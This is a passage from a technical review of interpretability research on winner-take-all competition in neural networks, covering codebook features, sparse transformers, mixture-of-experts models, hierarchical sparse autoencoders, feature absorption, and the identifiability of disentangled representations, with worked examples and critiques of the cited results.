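They then added codebooks to a language model with 410 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles. The competition was looser here, with at least eight winners per group.

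| Model | Active codes | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 50.52% |
| codebook for each attention head | 8 per head | 46.68% |
| codebook for each attention head | 64 per head | 48.44% |
| codebook for each feedforward block | 100 per block | 42.47% |
| 16 codebooks for each feedforward block | 64 per codebook | 48.46% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 46.75% |

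With eight codes per head, the model did about as well as an ordinary one less than half its size. Dividing the feedforward activations among 16 codebooks helped considerably, but it also raised the number of active codes from 100 to 1,024, so the gain may come mostly from the extra codes rather than the grouping.

For the next intervention, the researchers looked for codes that stayed active through most of a passage on some topic and switched them on while the model generated text. In one version, they replaced only the weakest active codes in a head. In the other, they replaced all eight active codes with copies of one topic code. They counted a text as on topic if it contained certain words, such as "song" or "music".

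| Topic | Normal | Weakest codes replaced | All codes replaced | Topic codes | Heads with topic codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 18 | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 18 | 8 |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% | 12 | 5 |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% | 17 | 11 |

All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each is based on 40 texts. If so, the smaller gains for films and songs could be due to chance, but the gains from replacing all the codes are far too large for that. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, switching on the codes for fire raised the share of stories that mentioned it from 2.5% to 100%.

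An intervention can still leave a code's meaning unclear. If a code represented both dragons and castles, switching it on would make the model write about dragons, but counting the word "dragon" would miss the castles. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some codes represent several features. Switching a code on shows that it can produce an effect, but testing whether the model normally depends on it requires switching it off where it would have been active.

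The last two columns of the table are some of the best evidence so far that a group can collect related units. If 18 codes were scattered at random among the model's 384 attention heads, almost all would be in different heads, but the 18 codes for video games were in just four. Part of the reason may be that few heads have codes for topics of any kind. And since eight codes per head can be active together, the codes for video games in one head may be near-duplicates rather than mutually exclusive variations. Counting how often they are active for the same token would show which.

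### Eight active units out of 8,192

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurement of what competition does inside a language model. Its model has five layers, with 8,192 units in each feedforward block. For every token, each block keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Some sparse autoencoders apply the same rule to the activations of a model that has already been trained, but this model is trained with the rule from the start.

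To score 100 randomly chosen units, another language model wrote a description of each from the passages that activated it most. It then used each description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the unit and ten that didn't.

| Model | Units per block | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| No competition, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| No competition, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
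| Eight active units | 8,192 | 0.866 |

This is a better test of competition than the SoLU rating because it includes a control of the same width. Extra units alone bring the score to 0.667, and competition adds another 0.2, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. However, the model needs eight times as many units as an ordinary one to predict text equally well. Only 3.5% of units were dead at this width, because a rule restarted rarely active units every 1,000 steps, but at twice the width 22.9% were dead.

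Korznikov and colleagues also intervened on the units. Given a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. When all but eleven units were set to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability, and removing only those eleven cut it to a fifth. Setting a hunger unit to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer units were enough to reproduce the prediction in the same way, and the median over the set was 12.

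They then trained an ordinary block of 1,024 units to copy one of the sparse blocks. Each unit in the copy drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original units, many of them unrelated, so polysemantic units came back when the features had to fit into less space. However, the model learned only from simple children's stories, and its units represent things like loud noises and verbs of planning. Each block is also a single group with eight winners, so its design, like SoLU's, doesn't show which units are variations of the same thing.

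### Competition between experts

Many large language models contain another kind of competition. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The units of a chosen expert are active together, so this is closer to the competition between groups that Xie, Hahnloser and Seung described in 2000.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a mixture-of-experts model called MoE-X to be easier to interpret. It uses two of its eight experts at a time. The experts set negative activations to zero, and the router favours experts predicted to have the fewest active units. The researchers trained several small models on chess games, where the units can be checked against the known positions of the pieces. Coverage measures how well the best single unit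 detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the board can be rebuilt from the units together. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GELU) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Negative activations set to zero (ReLU) | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU did worse than the ordinary model on both measures. Unlike the human ratings, these measures include a unit's misses and false alarms as well as its strongest activations, which may explain why the results differ.

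Yang and colleagues matched the models by the number of parameters used for each token, which gave the mixtures of experts an advantage. The eight experts had 16,384 units in total and the ordinary model had 4,096, so the mixture had four times as many candidates for the best detector of each property. In the researchers' preliminary tests, widening an ordinary model also raised its coverage.

Most of the improvement over a standard mixture came from having fewer active units within the chosen experts, not from the new router choosing experts better. Adding the router alone to the standard mixture raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.740, while setting negative activations to zero inside the experts raised it to 0.829 and reduced the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166.

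Other researchers try to name what each expert does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts are less polysemantic than ordinary feedforward blocks and often specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks. It also labels hundreds of experts automatically. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders with about a million features per layer, and found that in every layer, more than half of the features were each dominated by a single expert. Even if a layer had 1,000 experts, each would dominate over 500 features on average, so knowing which expert won narrows down the concept but doesn't identify it.

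## One child feature per parent in sparse autoencoders

Most sparse autoencoders have a flat dictionary. It may contain features for "dog", "corgi" and "greyhound", but nothing in the design connects them. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dictionary with two levels. Each upper feature, or parent, has its own small dictionary of child features. When the parent is active, exactly one of its children is also active, so the children form a winner-take-all group. The parent represents the concept, and the winning child represents its variation.

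The layout resembles a mixture of experts, where choosing the parents works like a router and each parent's small dictionary is an expert. But an expert in a language model can contain thousands of units, while each parent here has only 16 or 64 children, few enough to inspect one by one. The competition also takes place outside the language model, which is already trained and stays fixed.

### Dogs and corgis as directions

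The design comes from a claim about how language models represent categories. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2024) estimated directions for 957 related concepts in Gemma, using WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of which others. They report that the alternatives within a simple category form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four). They also report that the differences between the alternatives are at right angles to the direction for the category itself, after the space is rescaled in a particular way.

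A "corgi" vector is then the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what makes a corgi different from other dogs. Three dimensions are enough for an example with three breeds. Let the first number measure how strongly the input is about dogs, and let the other two describe the breed:

| | Direction |
|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) |
| Corgi, given dog | (0, 1, 0) |
| Greyhound, given dog | (0, −0.5, 0.87) |
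| Shih tzu, given dog | (0, −0.5, −0.87) |

The three breed directions form a triangle centred on zero, and each is at right angles to the "dog" direction. If the model represents a corgi as twice the dog direction plus the corgi direction, the corgi's vector is (2, 1, 0). The vector for a dog of no particular breed is (2, 0, 0).

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions, and they obtained similar results from random inputs. In 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, and any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same geometry for languages in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with three languages forming a triangle and four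 a tetrahedron. These shapes alone are weak evidence, but the paper also reports that similar languages lie closer together, which is more informative because random directions wouldn't produce it.

The autoencoder doesn't need the right angles, because any collection of dog vectors can be written as an average plus differences from it. The design's stronger assumptions are that the differences fit into a few dimensions and that one child is enough to describe them.

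### The forward pass

The autoencoder receives the list of numbers that the language model holds for one token at one layer. It tries to rebuild this list in four steps:

1. Compute an activation for every parent, keep the 32 largest and set the rest to zero.
2. For each active parent, use a matrix belonging to that parent to reduce the input to four numbers (eight if the parent has 64 children).
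3. Compute an activation for each of that parent's children from these few numbers, and keep only the largest.
4. Add up the contributions of the 32 parents and their 32 winning children.

If $S$ is the set of active parents, the rebuilt input is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in S}\left(z_j\, d_j + y_j\, e_j\right),$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of parent $j$, and $y_j$ and $e_j$ are those of its winning child, with the child's direction mapped back to the full space.

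For the corgi vector (2, 1, 0), the dog parent has an activation of 2. Its matrix discards the first number and passes (1, 0) to the children. Multiplying this by each breed direction gives activations of 1 for corgi and −0.5 for both greyhound and shih tzu. The corgi child wins, and the output is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), which equals the input.

The real dictionaries can't have exactly this geometry, because a simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions and a parent's 16 children have only four. Some children must therefore point in similar directions. The printed algorithm omits the step that keeps only one child per parent, although the equation and the text include it.

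Training mainly reduces the squared difference between the input and its rebuilt version. Muchane and colleagues added a second error term, with a weight of 0.1, for the version rebuilt from the parents alone. Without it, a parent could represent nothing itself and only switch on children that rebuilt the input on their own. A further penalty discourages duplicate parents, and a small one discourages weak activations.

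### Better reconstruction, with more to work with

Muchane and colleagues trained the autoencoders on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They collected the vectors by running the model on Wikipedia articles. About half the tokens were in English, and the rest were in 128 other languages. Each autoencoder went through the data four times. The baseline was a standard autoencoder that keeps the 32 largest activations from a flat dictionary.

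They measured how much of the variation in the vectors each autoencoder captured, and how much worse the language model predicted text when it used the rebuilt vectors. They plotted the results as curves without listing the values. The two-level design did better on both measures at every size they compared. With 64 children per parent, it roughly matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times the computation.

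The extra computation is small. Gemma 2-2B uses 2,304 numbers per token, so computing the activations of 16,384 parents takes about 38 million multiplications. Computing the activations of the 32 active parents' children adds about 0.6 million, or less than 2%.

But the two-level autoencoder rebuilds each vector from up to 64 active features, while the standard one uses 32. Each parent also has its own matrices for reducing the input and mapping the child back. With 16 children per parent, these matrices bring the number of stored weights to about five times that of a standard autoencoder with as many features as there are parents. Either the extra active features or the extra weights could improve reconstruction, even if the children aren't variations of their parent.

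A standard autoencoder with 64 active features would be a useful control. To measure what exclusivity contributes, the researchers would also have to vary the number of children each parent keeps, which they did not do in any of their ablations (runs with one part of the method removed). The ablations used a smaller dataset, Gemma's vectors for the 186,032 more common tokens in its output vocabulary. Removing the penalty on duplicate parents or the penalty on weak activations made no obvious difference to how interpretable the features were, though the penalty on duplicate parents helped prevent dead units. The researchers judged interpretability by reading examples and reported no scores.

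Rescaling the space mattered much more. Without the rescaling used in the geometric work, the features for the output vocabulary had no coherent meaning. But the main experiment on layer 20 used ordinary distances, and the researchers suggest that a different measure of error could greatly improve its features.

### What the children represent

Some of the published parent features look like concepts with variations. A parent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which exclude one another almost by definition. A parent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

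Other children aren't alternatives to each other. A parent for airports has one child for airports in the United States, one for the word "airport" and one for the size of an airport. A sentence about the size of an airport in Texas fits at least two of them. The parent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford, which is a place in that area, not a kind of Bay Area. The design requires only that a child be useful when its parent is active, and a child can be useful in many ways besides being a variation of its parent.

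Muchane and colleagues conclude that hierarchical meanings are "clearly emerging", but they don't report how many parents have sensible children. They published hundreds of examples, but the layer 20 examples in the paper show only cases where the child was strongly active. They also mention that some lower-level features remained hard to interpret. They did not use automated interpretability scores because earlier work had found them misleading.

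They also tested for duplicate features, such as separate ones for an English and a French full stop. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active features at the last token of each version. On average, two versions shared about 4.1 of these eight features in the two-level autoencoder and 3.4 in the standard one, and the two-level autoencoder had more overlap for all six pairs of languages. It is unclear from the description whether the eight features were all parents. If they were, some differences between languages may have moved to the children. That would be a good use of children, but the test then wouldn't measure how much duplication remains in the whole dictionary.

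### How a child can silence its parent

Sparse autoencoders are known to have trouble representing both a concept and its variations, and exclusivity makes this worse in a flat dictionary. Suppose such a dictionary has a feature for dogs in general, and training penalizes every active feature. The dictionary could represent the corgi vector (2, 1, 0) with two features, "dog" and "corgi, given dog", or it could learn a single feature that points along (2, 1, 0) and use only that. The error is zero either way, but the single feature incurs half the penalty. The dog feature then stays off for corgis and in effect represents "any dog except a corgi".

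Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs some of the inputs that the general one should respond to. Someone using the dog feature to find text about dogs would miss text about corgis without knowing it. In a related problem, feature splitting, a dictionary learns only the specific features and none for the general concept.

The two-level design prevents a corgi child from replacing its parent, since the child can be active only when the parent is. Replacing the parent would also have little benefit, because the limit of 32 counts only parents and a child can be active alongside its parent without counting toward it. But the parents still form a flat dictionary, so a parent for corgis could become active in place of a parent for dogs in some cases, as in other flat dictionaries.

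Muchane and colleagues tested for absorption with a standard benchmark that measures whether one feature captures the first letter of a word. If a "starts with S" feature fails to respond to "snake" because a snake feature is active, that counts as absorption. The two-level design showed less absorption than the standard one, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew, but the paper again reports these results only as curves. First letters are known for every word, but they are an odd test of a hierarchy of meanings, since "starts with S" is not a broader concept than "snake" in the way that "reptile" is.

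### When the parent alone is cheaper

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the reverse situation, in which a dictionary represents only the parent and loses the children. They ask when this would give a lower loss if several children can be active at once.

Let $v$ be the parent's direction, with length 1. Each child is the parent plus a difference of its own, $v + \alpha r_i$, where the directions $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to each other. The number $\alpha$ determines how much the children differ. When $k$ children are active, the input is their sum:

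$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i .$$

The total cost is the squared error plus a price $\lambda$ for every active feature. A dictionary with one feature per child rebuilds the input exactly with $k$ features, so it costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one feature and rebuilds $kv$. The missing part is the sum of $k$ perpendicular pieces of length $\alpha$, and its squared length is $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone therefore costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$, which is less than $\lambda k$ when

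$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} \qquad (k \ge 2).$$

| Children active at once | Cost with children only | Cost with parent only | The parent is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\lambda$ | $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ | never |
| 2 | $2\lambda$ | $2\alpha^2 + \lambda$ | $\lambda > 2\alpha^2$ |
| 4 | $4\lambda$ | $4\alpha^2 + \lambda$ | $\lambda > 1.33\,\alpha^2$ |

If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and the penalty is 0.4 per active feature, then with two active children the loss is 0.8 using the child features and 0.9 using the parent alone, so the children are worth keeping. With four active children, the loss is 1.6 using the child features and 1.4 using the parent alone, so the parent is better. As the number of active children $k$ grows, the penalty below which the child features are worth keeping falls towards $\alpha^2$.

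When only one child is active at a time, a single child feature can rebuild the whole input, and using the parent alone instead raises the loss by $\alpha^2$, whatever the sparsity penalty. Exclusive variations are therefore the most favourable case for learning child features. They also give a flat dictionary the least use for a parent, because adding one to the child feature would only raise the loss. A designer who wants both levels has to require the parent in some other way, as Muchane and colleagues did.

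The formula compares two pure dictionaries and gives little information about mixtures. Zhang and colleagues show that a parent combined with some of the children's differences never beats both pure dictionaries at the same penalty $\lambda$. They also consider Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first few features have to rebuild the input on their own. If that requirement produces a parent feature, each child's difference is worth its penalty when $\lambda < \alpha^2$, regardless of how many children are active.

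### Tests of the formula

Zhang and colleagues first generated artificial data with known parents and children. Across 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$, the predicted threshold was within 5.3% of the observed one. They found the observed threshold by calculating the loss of each pure dictionary for every sample and recording which was lower, so the agreement confirms only the algebra and the use of the most common number of active children as a summary. When they trained real autoencoders on artificial data, the threshold was about right in 12 of 16 cases. All four failures involved families of 16 children, for which the autoencoders kept a parent together with some of the differences.

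They then tested public autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model. They took 50 families from WordNet, such as a category and its members, gave the model one member at a time and recorded which feature was most active. Based on the theory, they expected the members of a family with a higher threshold to share one top feature less often. Before running the test, they committed to counting a correlation of −0.6 or lower as a success. The correlation was +0.41, and it was +0.49 when they repeated the test in a model more than twice the size.

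They attribute the wrong sign to small families sharing a top feature more often by chance. Correcting for this brought the correlations close to zero, so this effect explains the sign, but the results still don't support the prediction. They concede that part of the failure may be real.

They then developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent with how well they match the children. On the original families, its correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They finalized the procedure before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Families with randomly reassigned members didn't produce correlations this strong.

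The new result held up on fresh data, but it hardly tests the formula. The researchers had no count of active children, so they used family size instead, and then controlled for family size. That leaves $\alpha^2$ as nearly the only variable in the threshold. The correlations therefore mean that when a family's members differ more from one another, a shared direction fits the family less well compared with the individual members. Many other theories would predict the same. The model was also given only one member at a time, and under the formula the parent alone never has a lower loss in that case.

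In an intervention experiment, adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to predict the parent category, but adding a child direction had exactly the same median effect, 0.0523 on the model's scale. Random directions had almost no effect. The parent and child directions clearly affect the model's predictions, but this experiment can't separate a concept from its variations either.

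### Two breeds at once, or none

The rule of one child per parent can be wrong in two ways: no variation may apply, or several may.

The case where no child applies is easier. For (2, 0, 0), the dog without a breed, all three children have an activation of 0, so the one that wins adds nothing to the output. Muchane and colleagues saw this in the features for Gemma's vocabulary. In one version, the word "Queen" activated a parent for "king" at 0.53, and the winning child, for words like "crown", had an activation of about −0.001. A winning activation near 0 thus serves as a rest state, much like the extra 1 in the GSMax formula. Anyone who named children by counting their wins would have to ignore wins with activations near 0, or a child's name could depend mostly on inputs where it had almost no effect.

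The problem is bigger when a token has several variations at once. Suppose a sentence compares a corgi with a greyhound, and the model adds the two breed vectors at one token. The breed part is then (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), and the corgi and greyhound children tie with activations of 0.5 each. Keeping only the corgi child leaves 75% of the squared length of the breed part unexplained, and the output contains no sign of the greyhound.

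When all three breeds are present, their differences cancel out because the triangle is centred on zero. The children then receive the same input as for a dog of no particular breed, and only the parent's higher activation distinguishes the two cases. No rule for choosing children could undo this cancellation.

In the *HiPACE* model, where the differences are at right angles and don't cancel, a parent limited to one child leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2(k-1)$ when $k$ children are active. The model loses half of the information about the children when two are active and three quarters when four are. Training could work around the limit by learning a second parent for dogs, so that each parent could supply a different breed. The autoencoder would then represent the sentence correctly, but the dictionary would contain duplicate parents again, and a researcher reading the children of one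 would miss those of the other.

A simple alternative is to keep more than one child per parent. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a hierarchical autoencoder, inspired by Muchane and colleagues', in which each active parent keeps a fixed number of children, set by the designer. If that number is two, features for two breeds can be active together. But a sentence about one corgi also activates a second child, which can learn to represent something unrelated to the breed.

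### Why occurring together is not enough

In these designs, a child feature can be active only when its parent is. Earlier work used the same pattern to find hierarchies in flat dictionaries, counting one feature as another's parent if it is active nearly every time the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this test finds many false parents.

Some features are active so often that they automatically pass the usual test for being a parent. In one autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an older language model, a feature with no recognisable meaning was active on about 20% of tokens and appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features. Weak activations also cause errors. A feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" was slightly active whenever another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat", so the test counted the time feature as the parent of the political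 one.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a requirement about directions. For each candidate child, they train a probe to recognise the tokens that activate the child, and treat the probe's weights as the true direction of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of this direction's cosines with the parent's direction and with the child's. If the true corgi direction is (2, 1, 0), its cosine is 0.89 with "dog" and 0.45 with "corgi, given dog", so the score is 0.45. A political feature at right angles to the time feature would score 0, however often the two were active together. Because parent and child directions are usually nearly perpendicular, even an ideal pair can't score much above 0.71.

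The directions aren't sufficient either, but each test caught a mistake that the other would have missed. The true direction for a feature about Monday matched a feature for the word parts "Mon" and "Poly" slightly better than it matched the time feature, even though the word-part feature is about numerical prefixes and the "Mon" in Monday isn't one.

Their own autoencoder arranges features in a tree and turns a child off whenever its parent is off. They also train the upper layers to rebuild the input by themselves, which pushes a parent towards the concepts its children represent. Muchane and colleagues' extra error term has the same purpose but only a tenth of the weight. The method moves dead children to parents that need more of them, every 3,000 steps at first and less often later, so the number of children per parent isn't fixed in advance.

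The researchers evaluated each pair by checking whether the parent and child were both among the five features that best matched the child's true direction. Tree SAE had a substantially higher share of such pairs than three other designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, though these results also appear only in plots. The researchers acknowledge that some pairs in the tree still fail the test and that the design has many dead features. Muchane and colleagues didn't test their child features this way. Their design makes every child occur with its parent, so that co-occurrence can't show whether an airport's size is a variation of an airport.

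Tree SAE allows siblings to be active together, but on average they were less than 3% of the time. Much of this may come from the limit on active features, which makes it weaker evidence that real variations are mostly exclusive. In the sparsest two-layer version, about 26 of 6,144 upper features and only six of 18,432 lower ones are active for a token. Since each parent has three children on average, siblings would rarely be active together even if exclusivity played no part. Comparing the rate with that of randomly reassigned siblings would show how much the limit leaves unexplained.

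### A penalty instead of a limit

Exclusivity can also be partial. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes pictures and text, with an exclusive-sparsity penalty that discourages sharing without forbidding it. They divided each picture into regions of similar neighbouring patches and penalised a feature for being active in several regions.

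The competitors here are regions, and they compete for a feature. In every other design in this section, features compete for an input. If $n_{gj}$ is the number of patches in region $g$ where feature $j$ is active, the penalty for $N$ features is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g}\sqrt{n_{gj}}\Big)^2 .$$

A feature that is active on four patches of one region contributes $(\sqrt{4})^2 = 4$ to the outer sum. It contributes 8 if it is active on two patches in each of two regions, and 16 if it is active on one patch in each of four regions. All three cases have four active patches, so the increase comes from spreading them across more regions. A second penalty encourages the patches within a region to activate the same few features.

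The researchers tested the two penalties separately. Alignment is the overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region, and consistency is the degree to which patches in one region activate the same features.

| Penalties | Alignment | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Within-region only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

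The exclusive penalty improved alignment slightly but more than halved consistency. A feature can avoid the penalty by activating on only a few patches of one region, which leaves different features to cover the rest. The alignment score also uses the same regions as the penalty, so some improvement is unsurprising.

Liao and colleagues report that features responding to both pictures and text became more coherent in both. However, there were fewer of them. At layer 15, their share fell from 68% to 40%, while the share of features responding only to pictures rose from 27% to 58%, and those features became less coherent. The average visual coherence of all features that respond to pictures, weighted by each group's share, rose at layer 5 but fell slightly at the other three layers tested.

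The same kind of penalty could apply to the children of one parent. For two children with activations $y_1$ and $y_2$, it would be

$$(|y_1| + |y_2|)^2 = y_1^2 + y_2^2 + 2|y_1||y_2| .$$

The last term is zero unless both children are active. The children for corgi and greyhound could then both be active if representing both reduced the error by more than the penalty, while a sentence about one corgi would not need a second child. The designer would have to choose the weight of the penalty instead of the number of children.

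## Why competition does not settle which concepts are found

A limit or penalty on the active units in a group restricts how many respond to an input, but it does not determine which inputs each unit wins. For example, a group might receive four equally common inputs: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. If the group has two units that win equally often, it must split the inputs into two pairs, which it can do in three ways.

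| Division | Unit 1 wins | Unit 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | red square, red circle | blue square, blue circle |
| Shape | red square, blue square | red circle, blue circle |
| Mixed | red square, blue circle | red circle, blue square |

Two groups that learn any two of these divisions can together identify every input. For example, if the colour group indicates red and unit 2 wins in the mixed group, the input is a red circle. Each group has one winner, every unit wins half the time, and knowing the winner in one group does not help predict the winner in the other. All three pairs of divisions meet these conditions equally well, but only one pair is colour and shape. With more values per factor, the share of qualifying solutions that match the factors is much smaller, as in the count by Ren and colleagues.

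The usual remedy for dead units, a penalty on unequal use, can be harmful when features occur with unequal frequency. Suppose 70% of the inputs are red and, independently, 60% are square. Colour then splits the inputs 70 to 30 and shape splits them 60 to 40, but the mixed division (red squares and non-red non-squares against everything else) splits them 54 to 46, so the penalty favours it. A rule that winners in different groups must be statistically independent would select colour and shape, because the mixed division is no longer independent of either. But that rule works only if the real factors are independent too, and often they aren't, as with bananas, which are mostly yellow.

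### A theorem about continuous factors

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers depends on only one of the factors that generated the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Suppose there are $d > 1$ independent hidden factors with a joint density

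$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i).$$

Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new factor thus depends on every old one.

One such function takes two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose their values are 0.9 and 0.5. At those percentiles, a standard normal distribution has the values 1.28 and 0. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are both 0.91, and converting back to percentiles gives 0.82 for both new factors. If the first original factor drops to 0.5, both new factors drop to 0.5. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, so a list of their values would look just like a list of the old ones.

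Pictures generated from the old factors could equally have come from the new ones. A method given only the pictures must produce the same representation in both cases, and that representation can't be disentangled with respect to both sets of factors.

The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without independence. It doesn't cover a group whose output is one of five winners, because a discrete output has no probability density. The coloured shapes show that the same problem can occur in such a group, at least when all combinations are equally common. A method can still succeed in practice, but the theorem implies that it needs built-in preferences and data that suit them.

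### Choosing among 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing preferences work. They used variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few noisy numbers and rebuild the picture from them. A penalty keeps the numbers close to a fixed distribution, usually one in which they are independent and normal. The researchers trained six versions on seven sets of pictures whose true factors they knew. For each version and set, they used six penalty strengths and, at each strength, 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights. This produced more than 12,000 models, each with ten continuous numbers and no competing groups.

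The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if a researcher could recognise the lucky runs, but measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. The researchers also took the setting that scored best in one test, used it in another, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model, which should happen about half the time by chance.

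| Where the setting came from | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| same pictures, same measure | 80.7% |
| same pictures, different measure | 62.6% |
| different pictures, same measure | 59.3% |
| different pictures, different measure | 54.9% |

The first two rows require known factors for the pictures in question, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. Even with those factors, the procedure selects a setting but doesn't distinguish good seeds from bad ones. The choice of measure also matters, because the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled, according to the extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

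### Groups with ordered units

Competing groups did better in a later comparison. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) replaced each continuous number with a group of units that compete through a Gumbel-softmax, as in DISCOVER. The units have evenly spaced positions from 0 to 1, and the group outputs the average position, weighted by the units' outputs. For example, if three units at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 have outputs of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, the average is about 0.17.

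They argue that independent normal distributions with equal variance look the same after any rotation, so the true axes can't be identified from them. A grid of discrete positions, however, looks the same only after quarter turns, which at most swap or reverse the axes.

Random winners may also make training favour some concepts over others. In the coloured shapes example, suppose that rebuilding a picture with the wrong colour gives an error of 1, the wrong shape gives 1, and both give 2. If the groups represent colour and shape, a wrong winner in either group gives an error of 1. If they represent colour and the mixed division, a wrong winner in the colour group turns a red square into a blue circle, an error of 2, while a wrong winner in the mixed group turns it into a red circle, an error of 1. The average is then 1.5 rather than 1, so training favours colour and shape. This result depends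 on using an error measure in which changing both properties counts as a larger error than changing one.

The groups scored higher than continuous numbers in 31 of 36 combinations of dataset and measure. The table below gives median scores on one measure, the mutual information gap, for versions of both models with an extra penalty on dependence between the numbers. The gap is how much more information about a factor the most informative number contains than the second most informative one. A perfect score is 100.

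| Pictures | Continuous numbers | Groups | Groups, runs chosen without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 17.4 | 21.7 | 39.5 |
| C-dSprites | 14.3 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| SmallNORB | 25.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Cars3D | 9.0 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| Shapes3D | 34.7 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| MPI3D | 11.1 | 30.5 | 32.3 |

Groups helped on five of the six datasets, but even the best scores are far from 100. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the units in each group both compete and have an order. The result may not apply to concepts like dog breeds, which lack the natural order that sizes and camera angles have.

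For the last column, Friede and colleagues chose runs whose training loss changed least when they replaced the soft outputs with single winners. This partly solves the problem of picking good runs without labels. The chosen runs scored 22% above the median on average, but only about 11% above it when dSprites is excluded, and slightly below it on two datasets. The researchers concede that the correlation behind the method isn't strong.

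### Classes with three independent views

Unlabelled data do determine a set of hidden classes under some conditions. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) gives such conditions, building on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Each item belongs to one of $r$ hidden classes, and an observer sees three properties of it, or views. The views must be independent within each class. For example, if the classes are breeds and the views are head, coat and legs, then once the breed is known, the head must provide no further information about the coat.

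For each view, write a table with one row per class, giving the probability of each possible value. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every class occurs and the three ranks satisfy

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ \ge\ 2r + 2,$$

then the distribution of the views determines the class sizes and all three tables, apart from the names of the classes.

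For five classes the ranks must add up to at least 12. A table's rank can't exceed the number of classes or the number of values, and for almost all choices of probabilities it reaches the smaller of the two.

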